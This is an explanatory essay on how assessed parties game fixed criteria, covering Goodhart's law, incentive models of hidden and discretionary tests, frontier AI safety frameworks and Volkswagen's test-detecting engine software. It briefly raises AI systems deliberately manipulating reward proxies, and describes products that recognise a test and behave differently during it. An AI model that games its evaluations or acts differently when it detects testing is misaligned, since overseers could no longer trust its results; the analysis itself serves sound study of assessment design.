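# Strategic gaming of fixed risk criteria by the party being assessed

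## Fixed risk criteria and the ways of gaming them

Regulators, employers and governments often judge a party by a fixed criterion, meaning a test, score or threshold that is set in advance and decides the outcome with little room for discretion. Car makers face emission limits, schools face pass rates and banks face capital ratios. Each stands in for something harder to observe, such as how dirty the air gets or how much the children know. A party that knows the criterion can sometimes satisfy it without reducing the underlying risk.

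In the 1960s, some American jurisdictions judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that the police solve. Jerome Skolnick's 1966 study of policing described how a burglar caught in the act could plea bargain for a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries, since each confession cleared a case. Skolnick believed that burglars often confessed to crimes they had not committed. Any such false confession improved the department's figures and got the burglar out of custody sooner, while the real culprit stayed free.

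Gaming means acting to satisfy a criterion without a matching improvement in what the criterion is meant to track. It need not involve dishonesty or breaking a rule. The usual alternative to a fixed criterion is discretionary judgment, in which an assessor chooses what to examine, how to weigh it and what to conclude about the whole case. For example, an inspector might read the case files and ask how one burglar came to remember so many break-ins. We need evidence to tell whether discretion resists gaming any better, since a clever party can also flatter, lobby or wear down an inspector.

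### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Two statements of the problem from the mid-1970s have become proverbial, and they make different claims.

The first came out of monetary policy. Central banks in the early 1970s could not control inflation directly, so they began to set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018) is a first-person account, apparently by the economist Charles Goodhart, that a blog on central banking reposted without naming its origin. It says that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would explain some of the breakdown, but not why it looked worst for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. Goodhart concluded at a conference in Sydney in July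 1975 that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year.

That means a correlation economists observed while nobody was using it to guide policy is poor evidence of what will happen once somebody does. According to the reposted account, the remark was a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. The same account adds that authorities want to be seen to hit the targets they set, so they may go easy on a regulated party they perceive to be manipulating the outcome. The proverb leaves out this stake that the assessor can have in the gaming.

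In a 1976 paper, reprinted in a journal in 1979, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, proposed two laws he called pessimistic. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt the indicator will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He illustrated the first law with vote counts and census figures from Chicago. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anything political had depended on the census. His example of the second law came from Vietnam, where the American military had introduced the "body count" as a more conservative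 and verifiable measure of enemy casualties. Commanders then began to judge units by it, and having bodies to count became a military goal in itself. Campbell linked the My Lai massacre to that goal. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

The police example shows how Goodhart's and Campbell's claims differ. Once police bargain for confessions, the clearance rate no longer indicates how many crimes they have solved, which is Goodhart's point. Courts also hand out the wrong sentences, which is Campbell's point. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) draws a similar distinction between Campbell, who saw participants exploiting a metric, and Goodhart, who saw a structural breakdown in what one can infer about a system after its rules change.

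The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's comment on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was reworking a line from Hoskin (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her immediate subject was examinations. The more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less useful it is for judging a particular student.

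Strathern's version is catchier than Goodhart's and claims more. Goodhart said that a relationship between two quantities would *tend* to collapse. Strathern mentions only one quantity, the measure, and says without qualification that it stops being good. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a measure can lose some of its value under pressure and keep the rest. Campbell's "the more … the more" is the most useful form for testing the idea, since it implies that distortion should grow with the stakes.

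### Four mechanisms, one of them strategic

None of the three sayings explains how the breakdown happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but cannot observe it, so the regulator acts on a proxy *M* instead. The regulator picks a threshold *c* and permits every state of the world in which *M* ≥ *c*. This rule is a simple example of a fixed criterion.

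The regressional mechanism requires only an imperfect proxy. Let the proxy *M* equal the goal *G* plus random noise. A case with a high *M* probably has both a high *G* and lucky noise. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a case that scores 2 has an expected *G* of only 1. In Manheim's example, height correlates with basketball skill, but the few best players are unlikely to be the few tallest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this as the easiest form to counter, since a regulator who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount high scores accordingly. The discount corrects the estimate of *G*, but the regulator still can't tell which high scorers were lucky.

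How much harm the noise does depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. Among the top scorers, a higher *M* then goes with a lower *G*, so stricter selection makes the outcome worse.

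Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so anyone who learned from ordinary weather how readings relate to damage will misjudge a storm. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the behaviour changes sharply and ordinary cases give no warning.

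In the causal case, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. For example, a planner studies wind speeds, finds the windiest area and fills it with windmills, which slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the planner understands the original relationship perfectly.

The adversarial mechanism involves a second party with its own goals. In an example from Manheim, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. The students then ask more questions, and some of the new ones get in the way of learning. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their formula, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric,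 and does not include the regulator's real goal, *G*.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires a strategic party. The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only selection, and the causal one requires only a regulator who intervenes. A criterion can therefore fail even when every party is honest, so its failure alone does not show that anyone gamed it. The mechanisms can also combine, as when a strategic party knows where the measure fails and deliberately operates there.

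How much people game a formula also depends on what gaming costs them. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who can alter the inputs to a prediction formula at a cost. In a simple version, a lender's formula gives weight *b* to an item that an applicant can inflate, and inflating it by an amount *a* costs the applicant *a*²/2. The applicant gains *ba* in score and therefore stops at *a* = *b*, which raises the score by *b*². Doubling the weight on an item quadruples this distortion. With several items, the total increase in the score is the sum of the squared weights, which matches Hennessy and Goodhart's result for quadratic costs. Applicants therefore have the most reason to game the item with the most weight, much as Campbell supposed.

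With AI, the system being tested might itself act strategically. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained against a learned proxy for the quality researchers wanted. According to the paper, its results probably do not capture adversarial effects, because the models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The paper describes it as entirely plausible that later systems will be powerful enough to do so, and cautions against extrapolating its results to them.

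### A ladder of responses

A party that faces a fixed criterion has more options than complying or cheating. These options can be roughly ordered by whether the party acts on the underlying quality, the measure, the test or the rule itself.

1. Real improvement. The police catch more burglars, and the clearance rate rises as a result. This is what the criterion was for, and it is not gaming.
2. Shifting effort to what is measured. Employment offices that rated staff by the number of people they placed found them concentrating on the easiest applicants and neglecting those who most needed help. Much teaching to the test is of this kind.
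3. Fitting the product to the test. Soviet planners who set a factory's target by weight gave it a reason to make only its heaviest item, so that a nail factory would turn out the largest nails.
4. Recognising the test. The product detects that a test is under way and behaves differently for as long as it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.
5. Falsifying the input. Police officers leave a citizen's complaint unrecorded, or enter a serious crime as a lesser one, and the statistics then faithfully add up false entries.
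6. Choosing the test or the assessor. Campbell passed on rumours of remedial education programmes that admitted only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of those pupils had merely had a bad day and would do better next time whatever the teaching. A firm that picks the more lenient of two auditors is on the same rung.
7. Rewriting the criterion. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from a British higher-education think tank, lists bargaining around promotion criteria among the ways in which academics and managers respond to performance pressure, next to more familiar ones such as managing a portfolio of publications.

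A higher rung is not necessarily a worse offence. Falsification is the clearest case of fraud but sits in the middle, while rewriting the criterion, at the top, may happen in an open meeting with minutes. Manheim defines cheating as explicitly breaking rules, and gaming covers more than that. The useful distinction is whether the assessor ends up believing something false about the case. A police department that hides complaints deceives its overseers about the facts, whereas a factory that made only giant nails reported their weight correctly, and the planners were mistaken only about what weight could measure. Recognising the test is close to the border because the result accurately describes the product on the test bench but not in use. Classifying it depends largely on whether the rules forbid the trick or require the maker to disclose it.

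An experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, around 1970 shows how people argue over the border between falsification and fitting. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how far each pupil's test scores rose. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to specific items on the final test, which most observers thought a scandal. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, and that they had delivered them. Coaching pupils on *similar* items from other tests was still a matter of debate when Campbell wrote, and no sharp line separates the two practices. Prosecutors can deal with falsification but can do little about fitting, where the result is true but means less than it used to.

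### Frontier safety frameworks

AI developers have unusual control over the criteria used to assess them. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each issued one. These frameworks usually center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as enough to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or other action. A threshold described in words becomes a fixed criterion only when someone, ordinarily the developer, attaches particular tests to it and decides what result would count as crossing it. The developer also writes the thresholds, builds the model, chooses and runs most of the tests, interprets the results and revises the framework. Outside bodies test some models too, generally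 with the developer's cooperation, but the developer usually makes the final judgment about the evidence. It can also loosen a threshold in its own framework by publishing a new version, whereas a car maker that wants a looser emission limit has to persuade a government.

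## What economic theory predicts about rules, secrecy and discretion

The applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model inflate items that the lender's formula counts. A party can also meet a criterion honestly but neglect whatever it leaves out. Economists study this neglect with models in which an agent does work that benefits a principal, and the principal decides how to reward it. These models can also represent a regulator who hides the criterion, a firm that manipulates its results and an inspector whom a firm can persuade.

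### Rewarding only the part one can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Most earlier models gave the agent a single task, so they could not represent the opponents' concern. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks that compete for the same time and attention, including some that the principal cannot measure.

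Suppose a chemical plant divides its effort between *x*, the items on an inspector's checklist, and *y*, training its staff for emergencies, which the inspector has no way to score. It receives a bonus of *b* for each unit of *x*, and it chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

*bx* + (*x* + *y*) − (*x*² + *y*²)/2 − *xy*/2.

The term *x* + *y* is what the plant gains from safety work without any bonus, for example through fewer stoppages. The squared terms make each further unit of the same work more expensive. The term *xy*/2 makes each kind of work more expensive as the plant does more of the other, since the same staff do both. True safety is *x* + 3*y*, so a unit of training adds as much safety as three units of checklist work.

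With no bonus, the plant chooses *x* = *y* = 0.67 and safety is 2.67. With a bonus of 1, it chooses *x* = 2 and *y* = 0. The plant triples its checklist score without breaking any rule or reporting anything false, but safety falls to 2.

The plant expands each kind of work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. This gives 1 + *b* = *x* + *y*/2 for the checklist and 1 = *y* + *x*/2 for training. Solving these gives *x* = (2 + 4*b*)/3 and *y* = (2 − 2*b*)/3, so safety is (8 − 2*b*)/3. Each unit added to the bonus, up to a bonus of 1, therefore reduces safety by 0.67 units.

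This result depends on how strongly the tasks compete. If separate crews did the two jobs, the *xy* term would disappear, *y* would stay at 1 whatever the bonus, and safety would be 4 + *b*. More generally, if the competition term is *sxy*, the bonus lowers safety only when 3*s* is greater than 1. If the tasks helped each other, for example because trained staff work through the checklist faster, a bonus on *x* would raise *y* as well. In this model, an incomplete criterion does harm only when the work it omits is valuable enough and competes strongly enough with the work it counts, so Goodhart's law doesn't follow in the sweeping form that people usually quote.

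Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. If risk plays no part, the best bonus is the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. In the example, another unit of checklist work displaces half a unit of training, so the best bonus is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½. This means the regulator should charge the plant for doing well on the checklist. But a party can usually worsen its own score without effort, so such a charge would achieve little, and in practice it is often best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this can be true even when the measure is perfectly reliable.

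They work through an extreme case in which a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without care is worthless. The contractor enjoys working up to a point, and until then he will divide his time however the homeowner asks. If he has no preference between spending an hour on punctuality and an hour on care, any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

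These results all assume that people do some good work without a reward. Without the *x* + *y* term in its objective, the plant does nothing when the bonus is 0. A bonus of 1 then leads to *x* = 1 and a safety level of 1, which is better than none. Much of the argument over fixed criteria is therefore about how much firms would do for safety if left alone. Someone who expects them to neglect it should accept a crude measure, while someone who thinks they already do a fair amount should worry about what the measure will crowd out.

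Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some business practices that fit the theory. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent representatives where they found individual sales hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees of the same chains kept at least 90% of their sales. These facts were already known and have other possible explanations, so they support the theory only moderately.

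The franchise case also suggests a remedy. A franchisee owns the long-run value of the restaurant and loses money by letting it decline, so strong short-run rewards do less damage. Legal liability for accidents could have the same effect at a plant. However, in the model this kind of ownership works best when the agent is not very averse to risk and the asset's value does not vary much, and rare, ruinous accidents do not fit these conditions well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the principal should divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another.

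### Hiding which measure will count

A regulator who can measure both kinds of work might decline to say which one will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they could not tell which part the examiners would choose. In 2004 Bevan and Hood similarly proposed making the assessment of English hospitals, which were then scored on published lists of indicators, more random, even though this would make it less transparent.

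In the plant example, suppose the regulator will pay a bonus of 1 per unit on either *x* or *y*, and tosses a coin after the plant has done the work to decide which. A plant that cares only about its average payoff treats this as a bonus of 0.5 per unit on each. It sets *x* = *y* = 1, and safety rises to 4. This works only if the regulator can measure *y* when the toss selects it. If training is impossible to score, the plant knows that only the checklist can earn a bonus, so secrecy doesn't change its behavior.

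Secrecy does not account for all of the improvement. The table compares the draw with other schemes, and its last column covers the case where safety depends on whichever kind of work the plant does less of.

| Reward per unit | *x* | *y* | Safety if it is *x* + 3*y* | Safety if it is the lesser of *x* and *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 on *x*, announced | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
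| 1 on *y*, announced | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 on *x* or *y*, drawn after the work | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 on each, announced | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

An announced bonus of 0.5 on each task does as well as the draw, so the gain over the checklist bonus came from measuring training (*y*) at all. The draw saves money because the regulator measures only one task. But when safety is *x* + 3*y*, a regulator who can measure training does best to announce a bonus on training alone. The draw beats every single-task bonus only when safety needs both kinds of work.

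To find a case in which secrecy itself helps, Ederer and colleagues assume that one task takes the agent λ times as much effort as the other, and that the agent, but not the principal, knows which. American law schools are one of their motivating examples. Schools know better than the magazine that ranks them which indicators they can easily improve, and some have cut full-time places to raise their students' median test scores.

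If the principal announces equal rewards for the two tasks, the agent puts all its effort into the one it finds easier, even when λ is only slightly above 1. The principal could restore the balance by paying λ times as much for the harder task, but doesn't know which one that is. Offering both contracts and letting the agent choose also fails, because the agent picks the one that pays extra for its easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced contracts gets both types of agent to work on both tasks, as long as pay rises in a straight line with each score.

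Under the opaque scheme, a coin toss decides which task earns β per unit and which earns only *k*β, where *k* is less than 1. A risk-averse agent doesn't want its pay to hang on the toss, so it hedges by working on both tasks. The gap between its two efforts is

ln[(λ − *k*)/(1 − *k*λ)] / [*r*β(1 − *k*)],

where *r* measures its aversion to risk. For example, let the costlier task take 20% more effort (λ = 1.2), let only the drawn task pay (*k* = 0) and let β be 1. An agent with *r* = 1 puts 0.31 into the cheap task and 0.12 into the other. With *r* = 4 the split is 0.23 to 0.19. An agent who is indifferent to risk ignores the costlier task, just as it would under an announced scheme with equal rewards.

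Secrecy exposes the agent to the luck of the toss and to more risk from measurement error, since a reward that depends on one score does not average out the errors in two. If the errors are independent and total effort is the same, paying on the drawn task alone doubles the variance that those errors add to the agent's pay. An employer has to offer higher wages to make up for the added risk, while a regulator imposes the cost on the firms it regulates. The toss itself costs a more cautious agent less, because such an agent hedges more. In the example, its cost at *r* = 4 is a quarter of its cost at *r* = 1.

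Ederer and colleagues show that an announced scheme beats the coin toss in any of these cases:

- The principal knows which task the agent finds cheaper.
- The agent finds both tasks equally costly, and the measurement errors are not perfectly correlated.
- The agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks.
- The principal's preference for balanced effort is no stronger than the agent's preference for the cheaper task.

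If the principal cares enough about balance, the opaque scheme performs better when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other. It also performs better when the agent is very risk-averse and the measures are precise, or when the measurement errors are tiny or almost perfectly correlated.

These results depend on restricting pay to straight-line formulas. Ederer and colleagues concede that a sufficiently complicated announced contract could match the opaque scheme's incentives at lower cost, but they defend the coin toss because people can understand it. An announced rule that paid on the lower of two scores would also push an agent towards balance. I read the paper as an argument for secrecy only under the conditions above and where a regulator has to keep its formula simple.

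Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analyses secrecy in terms of the costs of learning and monitoring, using speeding drivers as a metaphor for pupils. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine a driver 50 for each mile on which they catch him speeding. If they hide, the expected fine is 5 per mile. A driver who loses 3 per mile by slowing down will then slow down on all 100 miles, but if the police announce where they are watching, he will slow down only on those 10 miles. A driver who loses 8 per mile will speed everywhere if the police hide, so they can slow him down on the 10 watched miles only by announcing them. Lazear concludes that examiners should tell pupils who find learning costly exactly what the test requires.

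This arithmetic holds even if drivers are not risk-averse, as long as the police cannot watch the whole road. It also exposes a weakness in the comparison with unseen examinations, which assumes that candidates respond to uncertainty by studying everything, when some give up instead.

### Tests that allow for falsification

Measuring more things may not help against falsification. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) examines how a regulator should design a test when it expects falsification. The main example is vehicle emissions. Each car has a true margin below the legal limit, which is negative if its emissions exceed the limit. The manufacturer knows how the test works and can secretly make the car appear to have a different margin, at a cost that grows with the difference between the apparent and true margins. That cost may include equipment, expected fines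 and damage to the manufacturer's reputation. The regulator sees only the test result and wants to approve exactly the cars that comply.

Suppose the margins are spread evenly from −3 to 2, so that 40% of cars meet the legal limit of 0. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and faking costs 1 per unit of margin. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 0, the manufacturer can get a car with a true margin of −0.9 approved at a cost of 0.9. If the regulator requires a margin of 1 instead, getting a non-compliant car approved means faking more than 1 unit, which costs more than approval is worth. For a car with a true margin of 0.3, the manufacturer only has to fake the missing 0.7, so it is still worth doing. As a result, only compliant cars pass, and all of them do.

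The regulator deliberately sets the pass mark too high and relies on compliant manufacturers to fake their results to reach it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this stricter mark an "operational standard" and the faking of results for clean cars "productive falsification". They show that every optimal test involves such faking, so a regulator that insisted on honest inputs from everybody would sort the cars less well.

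If faking is cheaper, no test can sort cars perfectly. At a cost of 0.4 per unit, the regulator should raise the pass mark to its maximum of 2, but a manufacturer can still fake a pass for a car with a margin of −0.25 at a cost of 0.9. Under a strict cut-off, manufacturers would fake passes for every car between −0.5 and 0, which is 10% of all cars. The best test instead gives a car with a margin of −0.25 a 10% chance of approval if its manufacturer doesn't fake. The manufacturer then expects to gain 0.1 either way, so it has no reason to fake. The chance of approval is 20% for cars just short of the limit and falls to zero at −0.5. Deliberately approving a few dirty cars therefore cuts the share of all cars that are dirty and pass from 10% to 1%.

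When faking costs less than 0.25 per unit in this example, the regulator also has to reject some clean cars. At 0.2 per unit, clean cars have only an 80% chance of passing, because a higher chance would make cheating worthwhile for the dirtiest cars. If faking is free, the test provides no information in the covert model.

A real regulator would have trouble using this design. It would need to know what falsification costs, and it would have to defend using a lottery to approve cars that had tested as too dirty. It would also encourage honest firms to do something the law may treat as fraud. More practically, setting the pass mark stricter than the legal limit screens out cheats whenever the cost of cheating rises with how far they have to shift the result.

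A regulator can also discourage falsification by detecting it. Perez-Richet and Skreta model this by letting the regulator observe how much the manufacturer falsifies. The test then needs more than two possible results, such as a range of grades. As falsification increases, the regulator gives the grades less weight, and eventually a grade that would have earned approval no longer does. A manufacturer that expects this has less to gain from cheating, even without a fine. Detection helps the regulator most when falsification costs little. When falsification costs nothing, the regulator can learn from the test only if it can detect falsification.

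All of this assumes that the test designer wants what the regulator wants. Suppose instead that the manufacturer designs the test, and that the regulator has no other information and approves any car whose expected margin is positive. The manufacturer could set the pass mark just above −2. The cars that pass would then have an average margin slightly above zero, so the regulator would approve them all. Without any falsified results, 80% of cars would pass, although only 40% comply. AI developers that choose the tests for their own thresholds are closer to this situation than to the one Perez-Richet and Skreta analyse.

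### Discretion as another target

Discretion helps most clearly when an assessor can see quality but cannot prove it in numbers. After a day at the plant, an experienced inspector may know how well the staff would handle an emergency but be unable to give it a score that a court would accept. Suppose the inspector can judge *x* + 3*y* correctly and rewards each unit of safety with 0.25. The plant chooses *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 1.5, and safety reaches 5. The reward totals 1.25, compared with 2 for the checklist bonus that lowered safety to 2. If the inspector can see only the checklist items, discretion loses this advantage, because a reward meant for overall safety becomes another bonus on *x*.

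Relying on an inspector's opinion also gives the plant a reason to try to sway the inspector. Economists call effort spent on swaying a decision-maker "influence activity". Holmstrom and Milgrom mention earlier work, by Milgrom alone and with John Roberts, on how an organisation's way of making decisions affects how people divide their effort between politicking and productive work. The multitask model can easily include influence activity as a task that the principal doesn't want done.

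Let *z* be the plant's lobbying. Its only benefit is its effect on the inspector, and it competes for staff time with *x* and *y*, as they do with each other. A unit of training improves the inspector's impression by 3. If a unit of lobbying improves it by 4 or less, the plant does not lobby, because safety work has benefits of its own. If lobbying improves it by 6, the plant sets *z* = 0.75 and safety drops from 5 to 4. If lobbying improves it by 10, safety falls to 2, the same as under the fixed bonus on the checklist. So a mildly gullible inspector can still do better than the checklist, but one who is easily swayed has no advantage over it.

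Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict employees' private business on company time most tightly when it can't measure their main work. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to sell. The same reasoning suggests that an authority that gives its inspectors wide discretion should protect itself with strict rules on gifts, private meetings and later jobs in the industry.

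Favouritism can weaken incentives even if nobody lobbies. Suppose the plant needs an impression of 4 to pass, and the inspector adds 2 for a friend and subtracts 2 for a stranger. A friend then passes with a true safety level of 2. That is below the 2.67 it would provide with no reward, so the requirement no longer affects it. A stranger has to reach 6 and may decide that approval isn't worth the effort. Neither plant has gamed anything, but any plant that sees the pattern has a reason to befriend the inspector.

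Discretionary rewards also require the plant to trust the authority. After the plant has delivered a safety level of 5, the authority owes it 1.25. The authority could claim that safety was poor and keep the money, and no court could check. Suppose that the plant would then never believe the authority again, and that safety would return permanently to 2.67. If the authority values safety at 1 per unit, it nets 3.75 a year while trust lasts and 2.67 afterwards. By lying, it gains 1.25 once and loses 1.08 in every later year. It does better to keep its word only if it values a gain next year at 54% or more of the same gain now, and an official who expects to leave soon may value it at less.

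The authority's promise is less believable when it has a good fixed criterion to fall back on. If it could fall back on the random draw, with a safety level of 4 at a cost of 1, it would lose only 0.75 a year by breaking its promise. To keep the promise, it would then have to value next year's gain at least 63% as much as this year's. Fixed criteria and discretion can therefore undermine each other, although people often recommend using both.

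A narrower kind of discretion avoids some of these difficulties. Ederer and colleagues consider a principal who sees the agent's scores on two tasks and then picks one of two agreed formulas, each giving more weight to a different task. A principal who wants to pay as little as possible picks the formula that favours the task with the lower score, so neglecting a task makes it more likely to get the greater weight. In an earlier version of the paper, they showed that this produces more balanced effort than choosing the formula by coin toss and exposes the agent to less risk.

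The result depends on whether the assessor is stingy or generous. In the plant example, suppose the assessor decides after the work is done whether to pay the bonus of 1 on *x* or on *y*. A stingy assessor pays on the lower one, so the plant sets *x* = *y* = 1. A generous assessor, who wants the plant to do well, pays on the higher one, so the plant puts everything into a single task. Regulators who want to be seen to hit their targets may be generous, as may auditors who hope to keep a client, so giving them discretion could make the gaming worse.

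### When each regime should be gamed more

For an announced criterion, the models predict a gap between the rewarded score and a measure of the same quality that has no consequences for the party. The gap should widen as the reward rises, and it should widen more when the same people do both the counted and the uncounted work than when separate teams do. If each kind of work helps with the other, the unrewarded measure should rise too.

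Secrecy should lead parties to spread their effort evenly across the tasks the assessor might pick, but it should not increase effort on tasks the assessor cannot measure or never picks. It should work best on parties that can comply easily. Those that find compliance difficult should do less under a hidden test than under an announced one, particularly when the assessor checks only a small part of the work. Secrecy should also become less effective as parties learn to predict which tasks the assessor will pick, as exam candidates do by studying past papers.

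Where falsifying results is possible but difficult, results should bunch just above the pass mark. Some parties in the bunch may be compliant ones that falsified their results to meet a strict standard, so the bunching does not show how many are dangerous. Raising the pass mark should reduce the share of non-compliant parties that pass, provided that bigger lies are harder to produce. If a device can fake any result equally easily, a higher mark should achieve very little. Parties may also differ in their skill at gaming. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta, work by Frankel and Kartik and by Ball suggests that scores then partly reflect that skill and are a weaker measure of quality.

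Economic theory predicts that the party being assessed will game an assessor's discretion more when the assessor sees little beyond the standard indicators, meets the party often, gains from a favourable verdict or expects to move on soon. Under those conditions, verdicts should vary with the assessor and the amount of contact, and should predict later accidents poorly. Replacing a checklist with judgment should help most where the checklist omits important work that a competent assessor can observe directly.

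Higher stakes should increase gaming under discretion as well as under fixed criteria. With a reward of 0.25 per unit of perceived safety, the plant lobbies only if a unit of lobbying improves the inspector's impression by more than 4. If the reward doubles to 0.5, that threshold falls to 2.67, so the plant may start lobbying an inspector it had left alone.

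## Products built to recognise or fit the test: vehicle defeat devices

The evidence of gaming in diesel cars is unusually detailed because researchers have read the software responsible and courts have examined how it worked. A defeat device is a design element that weakens a product's emission controls in normal use but leaves them working under test conditions. American law forbids such devices, and since the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly found manufacturers using them. On 18 September 2015 it accused Volkswagen of circumventing its tests. Volkswagen's cars controlled their emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), one of the two main pollutants in diesel exhaust, during the test, but some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road.

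### Why a laboratory test is easy to recognise

A new car model has to pass a laboratory test before its maker can sell it. The car runs on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn, and follows a speed set for each second of the test. The American FTP-75 cycle imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 17.77 km at an average of 34 km/h. The rules also fix the laboratory's temperature and the car's condition.

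Contag, Li and colleagues, computer scientists in Germany and California, point out in their engine software study *How They Did It* that these conditions are standard and public so that an independent party can run the test transparently and fairly. The manufacturer therefore also knows in advance exactly what the car's sensors will register during a test.

The signal that separates a test from normal driving can be very simple. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer mixture of fuel and air whenever the air conditioning was on. This dealt with a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Testers at the time kept the air conditioning off, so the excess emissions did not show up in the laboratory. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

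A running air conditioner rules out a test, but an idle one does not prove that a test is under way, because many drivers leave it off. Contag and colleagues found the same logic in the later devices they studied, which treat every trip as a test until something shows that it isn't. A crude detector is good enough if it errs towards running clean. If the software wrongly treats a trip as a test, the car only runs clean for a while on an ordinary road. If it wrongly rules out a test, the car may fail and the maker cannot sell the model.

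Small departures from the official test cycle can change a car's emissions. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports tests of a car on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), the European test of the time, and on two variants whose speeds stayed within 15 km/h of it. In one variant, NOx differed from the official cycle by only about 24 mg per km. In the other, it rose by 404 mg per km to about 3.24 times the official-cycle level, which implies an increase from roughly 180 to 584 mg per km. Both variants produced less carbon dioxide than the official cycle, so higher fuel use alone cannot explain the extra NOx. The measurements don't show the cause, but a regulator who ran only the official cycle would have missed the increase.

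*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) attributes the diesel scandal to Europe's reliance on a single, precisely defined test, the NEDC, which made recognising the test "a trivial software engineering task". Many countries have since replaced the NEDC with the WLTC. A newer cycle may represent real driving more closely, but a manufacturer can recognise it in the same way if it is just as fixed and public.

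### What the engine software contained

The Volkswagen cars used an engine control unit made by Bosch. This computer controls the fuel injectors and air valves using sensor readings such as temperature, speed and pedal position. Bosch wrote the software, and each car maker adapted it to its own models by setting certain constants. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had created the defeat devices that Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled, and no evidence that the car makers had written any of the code.

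Volkswagen's device centred on a switch named the "acoustic condition" in Bosch's documents. In one version, the switch came on when the engine started if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140°C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals. Almost any start meets those conditions. The car then stayed in its cleaner mode until a software check ruled out a test. Early versions used simple checks, such as the time since the driver first pressed the accelerator past a certain point. From about May 2007 the software also compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed.

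Volkswagen's software continuously compared the distance a car had driven with the range expected during a test, using a pair of curves for the least and greatest distance allowed at each moment. Suppose a published cycle takes a car 5 km in its first ten minutes, and the software accepts anything between 4.5 and 5.5 km at that point. A car on a motorway at 90 km/h will have covered 15 km, and one in heavy traffic perhaps 3 km, so neither can be on that test. Later versions of the software held up to seven pairs of curves, several of which closely matched official cycles. The car left its cleaner mode once it had strayed outside every pair.

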